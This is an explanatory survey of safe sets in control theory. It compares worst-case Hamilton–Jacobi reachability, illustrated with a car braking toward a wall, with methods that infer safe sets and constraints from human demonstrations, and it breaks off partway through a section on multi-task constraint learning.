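# Safe Sets from Worst-Case Reachability and Safe Sets Inferred from Demonstrations

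## What a safe set is, and two ways to obtain one

In control theory, a safe set is the set of states from which a controlled system can still avoid failure. Engineers use safe sets to decide when an aircraft should pull up on its own, or how close a driverless car may come to the one ahead. They can compute a safe set from a model, assuming that everything outside the controller's command behaves in the worst possible way, or infer one from records of people who operated similar systems safely. A worst-case computation tends to exclude many states from which the system would in practice have avoided failure. Observed behaviour can show where the computation is too strict, but people's habits are weaker evidence than physics. Researchers in robotics, automated driving and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) have not settled how much caution such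 evidence justifies giving up, or at what risk.

The state is the list of variables that describe the system now, such as a car's position and speed. The control is the input that the controller chooses, within limits, such as braking, accelerating or steering. The disturbance is the input that the controller does not choose, such as wind, an error in the model or another driver's steering. The model is an equation of the form ẋ = f(x, u, d), which gives the rate of change of the state x for each control u and disturbance d. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened.

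### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s each second. This figure is realistic, since *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a reference driver, based on UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, that brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. Ignoring the reaction time, the car takes 20/6 ≈ 3.33 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it travels 33.3 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2b) for speed v and braking deceleration b.

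If the car is instead 20 m from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, so its state lies outside the failure set. But full braking only reduces its speed to √(20² − 2·6·20) = 12.6 m/s by the time it reaches the wall, so no available control can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through the same example and calls such states inevitable collisions. Together with the failure set, they make up the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure cannot be ruled out, whatever the controller does. If d is the distance to the wall, the failure set is d ≤ 0, and the tube adds every state in which the car is moving towards the wall with d < v²/(2b). *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this gap between the two sets as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because an action can cause no failure now and still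 lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

The failure set depends only on the wall's position, but the tube also depends on the brakes and the road. If a wet road can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s², the car can count on only 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute the safe set for a vehicle on a race track with five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate). At higher speeds, the safe region shrinks away from the track's edges because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn away.

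The boundary at v²/(2b) is useful because the car can stay on the safe side of it. The margin m = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would remain after the car brakes fully to a stop. Under full braking, d and v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so m stays constant. A car that starts with m ≥ 0 can therefore keep m ≥ 0 until it stops. Control theorists call a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control policy keeps the system in it forever.

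Wang and colleagues require a safe set to exclude every failure state and to be control invariant, which means that from any state in the set, some control keeps the system in it. The set of all states more than 60 m from the wall with a speed of at most 20 m/s fails the second requirement. The car can stop in time from each of these states, but a car doing 20 m/s at 61 m leaves the set almost at once, however hard it brakes. A system usually has many safe sets. The states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, and the largest is the complement of the backward reachable tube.

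Engineers use safe sets in safety filters, which sit between whatever proposes the controls and the machine. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a monitor checks whether the proposed control keeps the system in the safe set. The filter passes the control unchanged if it does, and otherwise substitutes a prepared fallback, such as full braking, or the closest control that passes the check. The proposed controls can come from a person, such as a pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a filter built on set invariance to another F-16, the VISTA test jet.

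### Computing the set, or inferring it

Worst-case reachability needs a model of the dynamics, bounds on the control and the disturbance, and the failure set, but no record of anyone's behaviour. Under the strict definition in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), a state is safe if some control policy keeps the system out of the failure set against every disturbance policy. The calculation treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game, and for most systems an engineer solves it numerically through the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. For the car on the wet road, simple arithmetic gives a stopping distance of 50 m at 20 m/s. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the inputs. If ice takes away 3 m/s² of braking instead of the assumed 2, the car needs 66.7 m to stop, but the computed set still uses 50 m. The set also depends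 on the time horizon. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which the disturbance can force failure within a given period. A tube for the next half second would leave out a car 20 m from the wall, which can no longer stop in time but takes over a second to hit it. The same paper notes that the computation needed to solve the problem on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the classical method to small systems.

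The demonstration route starts from records of the states that people passed through, usually with the controls they used. It also needs an assumption that connects what they did with what is safe. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, assume that reasonable drivers do not put themselves where they could no longer avoid a collision. If so, the recorded states lie inside some control-invariant set, and the task is to fit that set, and the controls that go with it, as tightly as the data allow. The method can do this from collision-free driving alone, which matters because crashes are rare and nobody wants to cause them to get data. It still takes the vehicle's dynamics and the shape of the obstacle as given, and learns how fast drivers let themselves approach the obstacle. Other methods, such as inverse constraint learning,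 start from demonstrations and the rewards that the demonstrators were pursuing.

In the wall example, suppose every recorded driver going 20 m/s stopped with room to spare, and none was closer than 60 m to the wall at that speed. A safe set fitted tightly to these records would have its boundary near 60 m for that speed. The records don't show whether the brakes need that distance or the drivers disliked braking hard.

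### Errors, and what to measure them against

Let S be the true safe set and Ŝ an estimate of it. Conservatism is S ∖ Ŝ, the safe states that the estimate leaves out, and overconfidence is Ŝ ∖ S, the unsafe states that it includes. On a dry road, where the brakes deliver 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. An engineer who assumes 3 m/s² will require 66.7 m, and the states between 33.3 and 66.7 m are conservatism. One who assumes 8 m/s² will require only 25 m, and the states between 25 and 33.3 m are overconfidence. An estimate can also err in both directions at once. A rule to stay 30 m from the wall at any speed is too strict for a car below 19 m/s and too lax for a faster one, so the overall size of an estimated set is a poor guide to its quality.

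All this assumes that somebody knows S. For the wall, testing the brakes and the road nearly determines it. Other drivers are harder because the calculation treats their controls as a disturbance, and somebody has to choose which controls to include. One benchmark includes everything the other agent could physically do, while the second includes only what such agents actually do. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that different limits on the two cars' controls produce visibly different unsafe sets from the same equation. It also notes that the field had no universal agreement at the time on how to choose such assumptions.

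The choice of benchmark can change whether a set counts as conservative or overconfident. Leung and colleagues (2022) found that the worst-case calculation classifies two cars side by side in adjacent highway lanes as unsafe, since the neighbour could swerve, and they call this impractical. The calculation is correct by the physical benchmark, with no conservatism, but it is badly conservative by the behavioural benchmark, because drivers alongside one another nearly always keep to their lanes. A set that admits ordinary side-by-side driving is about right by the behavioural benchmark but overconfident by the physical one.

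What drivers do is part of what they can do, so a state that is safe against everything they can do is also safe against what they actually do. The physical safe set therefore lies inside the behavioural one, as long as the ego agent (the car under control) keeps its own full range of controls. The two sets then differ only in the states that are inside the behavioural set but outside the physical one. An estimate that includes some of these states becomes more overconfident when measured against the physical set, but less conservative when measured against the behavioural set.

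Leung and colleagues (2022) computed unsafe sets for pairs of highway cars over a two-second horizon. The worst-case calculation marked 10.92% of the grid points in the state space as unsafe. A second calculation, with control limits learned from drivers, reclassified 1.30% of all grid points from unsafe to safe, or about 12% of the unsafe region. This is overconfident by definition when measured against the worst-case set. Whether the relaxation was justified depends on what the other drivers would have done at those points, which cannot be determined by comparing the two computed sets. Leung and colleagues also tested the cruder assumption that both cars brake in a straight line. This admitted 1.52% of grid points that the worst case excludes, and excluded 2.52% that the worst case admits, presumably because it also forbids the ego car to steer away.

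Both benchmarks depend on choices. For the physical one, an engineer has to choose the bounds, whether the tyres are on ice or dry asphalt. The behavioural one needs a population of drivers and a cut-off for excluding rare behaviour, since some driver has at some point swerved without warning. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules with minimum distances, makes these assumptions explicit through parameters for how hard other cars may reasonably be expected to brake or turn in. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says these parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and can be tuned to where the vehicle drives. A safe set that matches the behavioural benchmark in one city may include unsafe states in another.

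### What each error costs

Either error makes a safety filter intervene at the wrong distance. If the filter uses the set that assumes 3 m/s² of braking, it takes over from the driver 66.7 m from the wall, twice as far out as the brakes require. A driver who meant to turn off 50 m before the wall can't reach the turn at that speed. If the filter uses the set that assumes 8 m/s², it waits until 25 m and brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at 10 m/s. Better fallback controls would not help, because no controls can prevent the crash once the car is outside the true safe set.

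On the road, conservatism mostly limits what the car will do. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety under the worst variation in vehicles, road geometry and surface. They found that allowing for this variation may significantly reduce what the vehicle is permitted to do, and that in some situations no guarantee is available. A filter that treated every car in the next lane as a threat would restrict the car further by intervening in ordinary overtaking.

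Conservatism can also cause harm. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected when they needed it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study of what counted as interference, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed detections, because doors that close on an undetected person may injure them, while doors that reopen unnecessarily will at worst make passengers take the stairs.

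## Computing a safe set against the worst case

The worst-case calculation gives every state a number that measures how close the system will come to failure if the controller does the best it can and the disturbance takes the most harmful values within its bounds. States where this number is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, and all other states are safe. Engineers compute the number by solving the game between control and disturbance backwards from its end.

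### From a game to an equation

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) gives the standard derivation. It starts from a function l(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. Usually l is the signed distance to the failure set. For the car and the wall, l is the distance to the wall, written p from here on because d now stands for the disturbance.

Pick a starting state x at time t, a control signal and a disturbance signal. The system then follows a single trajectory, and its score is the smallest value of l along the way, up to the end of the horizon T:

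J = min over τ from t to T of l(x(τ))

Because the score uses the smallest value and not the last one, a car that hits the wall and rolls back still scores as a crash. The controller makes J as large as it can, and the disturbance makes it as small as it can. The value function V is the score that results:

V(x, t) = inf over d(·), sup over u(·), of J

If V(x, t) ≤ 0, some disturbance within the bounds forces failure before T, whatever the controller does. The tube's edge is the zero level set, where V = 0. The result also depends on the order of moves. In the usual set-up, the disturbance can depend on the current control but not on later ones, which Leung and colleagues (2021) describe as an informational advantage for the other agent.

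Nobody can search through all possible signals, so the calculation breaks the game into short steps. Over a short time δ there are only two possibilities. Either the system is now as close to failure as it will ever get, and V equals l(x), or the closest approach comes later, and V equals the value of the state that the system reaches after δ:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + δ·f(x, u, d), t + δ) }

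To first order, the value at that next state is V + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d)), where the gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Substituting this, subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and letting δ shrink gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d)

Both terms inside the braces must be at least zero, and one of them must equal zero. The condition l − V ≥ 0 means that the value never exceeds the present distance to failure. Where V is strictly below l, the closest approach still lies ahead, so ∂V/∂t + H must be zero, and V stays constant while both sides play optimally. (V can have kinks where no gradient exists, and mathematicians then use a weaker notion of solution.)

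H also gives the fallback control for a safety filter. Bansal and Tomlin note that a system that starts outside the tube may use any control until it reaches the tube's edge, where it must switch to the control that attains the maximum in H.

The wall example has a solution short enough to check by hand. The brakes supply u between 0 and 6 m/s², and the wet road takes away d between 0 and 2 m/s². While the car moves, p changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −(u − d). Try V = p − v²/8, which is the earlier stopping margin with 4 m/s² of usable braking. Its gradient is 1 with respect to p and −v/4 with respect to v, so

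H = max over u, min over d, of [−v + (v/4)(u − d)] = −v + (v/4)(6 − 2) = 0

With a long enough horizon, V no longer depends on time, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The other term, l − V, equals v²/8 and is never negative, so the inequality holds. At 20 m/s, V reaches zero at p = 400/8 = 50 m. Without the disturbance, the same steps give 33.3 m.

### One backward step on a grid

Most systems have no such formula, so a solver stores V at the points of a grid and applies the short-step rule at each point. For the car, the grid could have speeds of 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 20 m/s and distances every 2 m, with steps of one second. Under full braking with the worst disturbance, a car that starts a step at speed v loses 4 m/s and covers v − 2 metres.

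The solver starts at the end of the horizon, where V = p everywhere, so a car 4 m from the wall at 8 m/s has the value 4. One step earlier, the solver computes where the same car could be one second later. Without braking, it would be at −4 m, which is 4 m past the wall's surface. With full braking, it would be at −1 m if it lost no grip and at −2 m with the full loss. The solver uses the best control against the worst disturbance, which here means full braking with the full loss, and gets −2. This is smaller than the present distance of 4, so −2 becomes the new value, and the point joins the tube.

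After updating every grid point, the solver repeats the step with the new values. At 20 m/s, the distance that the car needs grows from 18 m after one step to 32, 42, 48 and then 50 m after five. The car would be at rest by then, so further steps change nothing. Stopping the solver after two steps would have given a distance of only 32 m, so for a lasting guarantee it has to run until the values stop changing. Real calculations use finer steps. For example, *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of 0.05 seconds over a horizon of 12 seconds for a racing car.

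### What the guarantee takes for granted

A system that starts outside the tube and uses the computed control at its edge will not fail, provided that the dynamics are correct, disturbances stay within their bounds, the failure set is complete, the state is known and the solver is accurate. Qadri and colleagues add that the method returns the smallest possible unsafe set for its inputs. With an exact solver, any excess caution therefore comes from the inputs, such as a bound on lost braking that no real road ever reaches. Errors in the inputs can also make the result overconfident.

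In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested a computed tube on X1, a full-size research car with electronic steering and brakes. X1 had to swap lanes with a second car that started alongside it, at an average of about 8 m/s. A person drove the second car, which was either a virtual vehicle controlled by joystick or a 1/10-scale radio-controlled model, and sometimes swerved carelessly into X1's path. A planner proposed X1's route about three times a second, and a tracking controller turned it into steering and force commands 100 times a second. When V fell to 0.05 or below, the tracking controller had to favour commands that would stop V falling further whatever the other car did. This leaves the controller more freedom than a filter that switches to the single most evasive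 command.

The constrained controller was almost as safe as a switching filter, as measured by how far V fell below zero and for how long. Its accelerations were almost as gentle as those of a controller that ignored the other car. But V dropped below zero in every experiment and simulation, including those with the switching filter, although this should be impossible in theory. Leung and colleagues traced this mainly to their model of the steering, in which the angle could change instantly. X1's steering takes about two seconds to move from one limit to the other, so the car could not perform some of the escape manoeuvres behind the "safe" label.

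A larger buffer would not have solved the problem. V once fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, so the controller would have had to react at a value above 0.5. But V was already about 0.5 when the two cars were driving side by side, so a buffer that large would have prevented X1 from ever completing the lane swap.

The dynamics also include tyre grip. Sahin and colleagues point out that a safe set computed with too high a friction value can include states from which a car on a slipperier road could not recover.

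**Disturbances within their bounds.** On the icy road from the earlier example, a car that relies on the computed 50 m hits the wall at 10 m/s. The solver can't detect that the bound is wrong, because the bound is one of its inputs. When the disturbance is another vehicle, the bound describes what that vehicle can physically do, which also takes some guessing. Leung and colleagues (2020) assumed that the other car had no higher top speed and no more lasting control authority than X1. They note that real cars have different engines, and that against a more capable car the unsafe set may keep growing as the horizon lengthens.

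**A complete failure set.** In some of the faster trials, X1 avoided the other car by swerving out of its lane. The failure set contained only collisions between the two cars, so leaving the road counted as safe. Leung and colleagues then added a virtual wall at the roadside, and in one version they gave the wall its own tube. In simulation, that version made the car brake almost to a standstill before steering away from the wall, because the constraint acted only at the last moment. Limiting the car's sideways position along the whole planned path produced a smoother return to the road.

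Combining separately computed tubes can also miss failures. Bansal and Tomlin studied two vehicles that try to avoid both a pursuer and each other. Engineers usually compute a tube for each pair of vehicles and take the union, but the true unsafe set is usually larger, because a manoeuvre that avoids the pursuer may cause a collision with the third vehicle. Even a small choice in defining the safety margin can leave failures out. Sahin and colleagues measure the margin from the car's centre of gravity to the track's edge, ignoring the car's width, so the outer wheels can cross the edge while the margin is still positive.

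**The method assumes that the state is known.** If a sensor reads 50 m when the wall is 45 m away, a car on the wet road that uses this reading and starts to brake at the computed limit will hit the wall at 6.3 m/s. In the trials with the virtual car, X1 had the other car's exact state. Leung and colleagues also ran trials in which X1 tracked the radio-controlled car with laser scanners, at an average of 4 m/s. They report some successful runs, though V again dipped briefly below zero.

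### The cost of a grid, and neural solvers

The solver's accuracy depends on how fine the grid is, and each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Leung and colleagues (2020) needed seven variables for two cars. They used 13 points for each of the two relative positions and 9 for each of the other variables, about 10 million points in all, and the computation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. Even so, neighbouring points were 2.5 m apart along the road. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit for direct use at about five variables and comment that a grid this coarse quickly accumulates numerical errors. They used 101 points per variable for a three-variable problem, or about a million points. Seven variables at that resolution would need about 10¹⁴ points, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take more than 800 terabytes.

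Faster hardware helps with small systems. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) run a standard grid solver on a graphics processor, fast enough to recompute tubes while a robot is operating. Their solver handles two to four variables, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time as input and returns an estimate of V. The network trains without precomputed values of V. Training samples random states and times and penalises the network according to how far its output is from satisfying the variational inequality. It begins at the end of the horizon, where V must equal l, and gradually extends to earlier times. The inequality contains the gradient of V, so the network must estimate both V and its gradient accurately.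 Bansal and Tomlin used sine activation functions for this reason, and found that three more common activation functions gave errors about ten times as large.

Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on a chase between two vehicles, a standard benchmark with a nearly exact known solution. It misclassified 0.43% of states by volume. Training took about 16 hours for this problem, which has three variables, and 25 hours for a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle. When they described the chase with six variables instead of three, training took only about an hour longer, whereas a grid would have needed the square of the original number of points. But the network always makes some error, which they acknowledge makes a theoretical guarantee difficult.

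The direction of an error matters more than its average size, because only values that are too high cause unsafe states to pass as safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepReach's training penalises both directions equally. Its own method penalises errors mainly in the dangerous direction and aims for a margin ε in the other. The paper proves that the exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true V, and is below it by at most ε times the remaining time. A network that kept the full margin everywhere would also tolerate errors in the model that changed H by no more than ε. In simulations with up to 13 state variables, the method classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and a newer variant did.

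The trained network meets the condition only approximately, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe. If engineers knew the largest violation δ over all states, they could restore the guarantee by treating every state with a value up to δ times the horizon as unsafe. But they can test only finitely many states, so their estimate of δ holds only with some probability.

Solvers have continued to scale to more dimensions since DeepReach. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) covers problems with 2 to 50 dimensions and reports close agreement with reference solutions, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) covers problems with up to 80. These are benchmark problems, presumably with some structure that makes a reference solution possible, since no grid solver could handle a general system of that size. However, *Contract2Reach*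 (2026) finds that standard equation-trained networks, applied directly, do not give accurate value functions, and that methods which scale still need extensive tuning to be reliable. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) still describes the number of state variables as a significant limitation of the traditional numerical approach for robot arms, humanoids and groups of robots.

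The best recent evidence from a real vehicle comes from Sahin and colleagues, who trained a network for a car model with eight state variables. The network takes the friction coefficient and the track's shape as inputs, so it can be used in many conditions. On 11 simulated tracks not used in training, its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of that of networks trained for each track, and it reduced speed by at most 0.09 m/s. They then used it as a filter on a full-size car near the limit of its grip, while a professional driver tried to approach the boundary. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session. Sahin and colleagues still call the tube uncertified and present the result as empirical. The filter also needs a friction value as input, so it depends on a correct estimate of grip.

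### Other drivers as adversaries

The controller usually has more authority than wind or lost grip, even when these disturbances are at their bounds. If the disturbance is another driver, the physical bound includes full braking, acceleration and steering, about as much as the ego car can do itself. The worst case is also assumed to be a driver who wants a crash, responds instantly to whatever the ego car does and never makes a mistake. A state is safe only if the ego car could escape such a driver. A region behind the other car is therefore unsafe if the ego car is faster, because the other car might brake hard, and a region in front of the other car is unsafe if the ego car is slower.

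To save a state variable, Leung and colleagues (2020) made the opponent even stronger by letting the human-driven car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, the human driver could make X1 swerve just by keeping slightly to X1's side of their own lane. Leung and colleagues describe their tube as not conservative enough about the robot car and too conservative about the human one. These errors don't cancel out, because X1 gave way to a driver who posed no threat and still relied on steering it didn't have in an actual emergency.

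Some planners take a more pessimistic approach than the game by keeping the ego car out of the other car's forward reachable set, which contains every place that car could get to within some time. This set grows quickly with the horizon, and the approach ignores the ego car's ability to react later. Leung and colleagues (2021) show that checking whether two cars' forward sets overlap amounts to the same game with both cars trying to collide. The backward calculation instead assumes that the ego car will try to avoid a collision.

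*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares two safety filters in simulated traffic. The worst-case filter allows for everything the other car can physically do, while the second allows for a narrower range of actions based on the manoeuvre expected from the other driver. In five of six test cases, the worst-case filter pushed the car further from its planned path. In one roundabout case, the average deviation was 59% larger and the filter spent 60% longer in control. Without any filter, the cars came within a metre of each other in 55 recorded instances, compared with 4 for the narrower filter and 2 for the worst-case one. But the simulation gave the narrower filter perfect predictions, and the other car followed a realistic path and never tried to cause a collision. These conditions make the test a poor measure of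 the benefit of worst-case caution, though it can still measure how much that caution disrupts driving.

With more than one adversary, the safe set may be empty. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahati, Gibson and Bayen, 2021), a short work-in-progress paper, considers an automated car in a lane between two human drivers. The automated car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 and the human drivers at up to 1.5 (presumably in m/s²). The automated car has a safe set if only the leading driver is adversarial, but not if both drivers are.

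The leader brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 1.5 m/s², so the gap between them shrinks with an acceleration of 3 m/s², whatever the middle car does. If all three start at the same speed with 60 m between the outer two, the gap closes after √(2·60/3) = 6.3 seconds. A larger initial gap only delays the crash. A safety filter based on this result would be of little use, because it would flag every state as unsafe, including ordinary driving in a queue.

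Bahati and colleagues then replaced the hostile follower with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which a driver slows down as the gap ahead closes. For the follower, only the reaction time was still set to the worst case. The safe set was now non-empty, even though the leader was still adversarial, but it does not protect against a follower who fails to brake. The researchers warn that any such model will sometimes fail to match what people do, and that its accuracy depends on the driver and the circumstances.

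Researchers who study robots around people still use the worst case as their reference. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes the ideal filter as the most permissive one within the largest set where safety holds against the opponent's worst action. Leung and colleagues (2020) doubt that absolute safety is a realistic goal on a crowded road. For states already inside the tube, they suggest using V as a cost and redefining l to reflect the severity of a collision, for instance through its kinetic energy. The controller would then favor a slow or glancing impact over a fast one. This approach still assumes an adversarial driver, but it no longer guarantees that the car will avoid a collision.

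## Inferring a safe set from the states demonstrators visit

Records of safe driving contain only positive examples, states that were probably safe. A state that nobody visited may be unsafe, but it may also have been slow or unpleasant to pass through, or out of the way. A method's assumptions about unvisited states largely determine whether the safe set it infers errs towards conservatism or overconfidence.

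Suppose a woman crosses a floor four tiles long and three wide, and can step to any adjacent tile, including diagonally. The middle row consists of tiles A, B, C and D, and she walks from A to D. The straight path over B and C is 3 tile widths long, but she steps diagonally into the top row, goes one tile along it and steps diagonally down to D. Her path is 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83 tile widths long. If she wanted the shortest safe path, at least one of B and C must be unsafe. Her walk doesn't suggest that the bottom row is unsafe, because a detour through it would have been equally long. If she instead avoided B only because it was wet and she wanted dry shoes, every tile may be safe.

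A second person then walks the third column from top to bottom, over C. If that walk was safe, C is safe, so B must be the unsafe tile. More walks along the first path would not have shown whether B or C was unsafe.

### Shortcuts that the demonstrator declined

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm needs the demonstrator's cost function (path length, for the tiles), the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each task. If a demonstration has the lowest cost that the constraints allow, any lower-cost trajectory that satisfies these known conditions must break an unknown constraint somewhere.

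Most systems have far too many cheaper trajectories to list, so the algorithm samples them with a method called hit-and-run. It starts from one cheaper trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories and moves a random distance without leaving the set of cheaper ones. After enough repetitions, the samples cover the whole set evenly. The algorithm then divides the state space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program looks for values that satisfy two kinds of condition:

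sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration = 0

sum of O(z) over the cells of each declined trajectory ≥ 1

For the tiles, the woman's walk gives O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1, because A and D are known to be safe. The second walk gives O(C) = 0, so O(B) must be 1.

Usually many assignments satisfy all the conditions. To find which cells must be unsafe, the algorithm sets each cell to safe in turn and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. A long declined trajectory is weak evidence because any of its cells could be what makes it unsafe. The algorithm therefore also samples replacements for short segments of the demonstration, keeping the rest fixed. If a declined trajectory differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

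Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) unsafe sets were possible. The cells visited in four demonstrations reduced this to 256, and the shortcuts the demonstrators didn't take reduced it to 3. More demonstrations couldn't distinguish between these three, because no task on that grid has a shorter path that passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

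The method guarantees only that the cells it marks unsafe are unsafe, provided that the grid lines up with the true unsafe region and the algorithm checks each sampled trajectory in every cell it crosses. An engineer who treated all the other cells as safe would be overconfident, even though Chou and colleagues call the estimate conservative. They prove that, with trajectories recorded in discrete steps, the method can identify only unsafe states within one step's travel of the region's edge. Deeper states stay unmarked because a path that reaches them also crosses other unsafe states. In their experiments, the guaranteed unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true one. An engineer can fill in the rest by assuming, for instance, that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This improved the results, but the filled-in cells are not guaranteed to be correct.

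If the recorded steps are too coarse to register every cell, marked cells can also lie outside the true region, by up to the distance the system can travel during the longest sampled segment. In a driving simulator where people steered around an obstacle, the longest trajectory lasted 19.1 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car covers 191 m in that time, so the guarantee would have little practical use.

The assumed cost function matters even more. Suppose a driver doing 20 m/s wants to stop at the wall and starts braking 60 m away. Braking steadily at 3.33 m/s² stops the car there in 6 seconds. The driver could instead have continued at 20 m/s for another 26.7 m, braked at 6 m/s² and stopped after a total of 4.67 seconds. If the assumed cost is travel time, the algorithm concludes that the faster trajectory breaks a constraint. But the car can stop in time from every state on that trajectory, and the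 driver may just have wanted a smooth stop. If the cost also penalised hard braking, the demonstration might be optimal, and the algorithm would then not infer the false constraint.

People's demonstrations can also be suboptimal for reasons other than constraints. If a demonstration's cost is at most 10% above that of the best safe trajectory, the only trajectories certain to be unsafe are those whose cost the demonstration exceeds by more than 10%. In the driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and let the probability of being unsafe fall to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's. The reconstructed unsafe region had the largest error of all their experiments.

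### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace strict optimality with a tendency to prefer better trajectories. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do.) They assume that the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its reward R(ξ). A constraint C removes some trajectories, and the remaining ones share the probability:

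P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all trajectories that C allows. The reward is given, so C affects the probability of the demonstrations only through Z(C). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

There are seven three-step paths from A to D, the straight one and six detours of 3.83 tile widths. If we consider only these paths and the reward is minus the path length, the straight path has a probability of 28% and the woman's actual path has a probability of 12%. Forbidding B raises the probability of her path to 25%, and forbidding C as well raises it to 50%. Forbidding one of the two central tiles in the bottom row then raises it to 100%, although her walk gave no reason to think this tile was unsafe.

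Scobee and Sastry point out that, in general, if any combination of states and actions may be forbidden, the most likely constraint forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. They suggest restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, such as unsafe sets computed by reachability. Their algorithm adds simple constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next addition would improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories by less than a chosen threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that penalises the size of the constraint set, with a weight that must also be chosen.

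The researchers tested the algorithm on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They learned the reward from walks across the empty floor instead of guessing what people wanted. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor but missed some of its squares, which the marked squares already made unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three squares elsewhere as constraints. Adding the missing squares would have required a lower threshold, which could have added more false ones. In a simulated grid world, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

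This method is also sensitive to demonstrators' mistakes, because a single demonstration that crosses a forbidden square prevents the algorithm from learning that the square is forbidden. It requires a finite set of states, so *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates a continuous pendulum with a table before applying the method.

### Learning one constraint from many tasks

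*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats the inference as a game and avoids both sampling trajectories and listing candidates. One player trains a policy to earn reward, and the other chooses a constraint that separates this policy from the expert. The constraint is a function c of state and action, with values between −1 and 1. J(π, c) is the expected total of c over the task under policy π.

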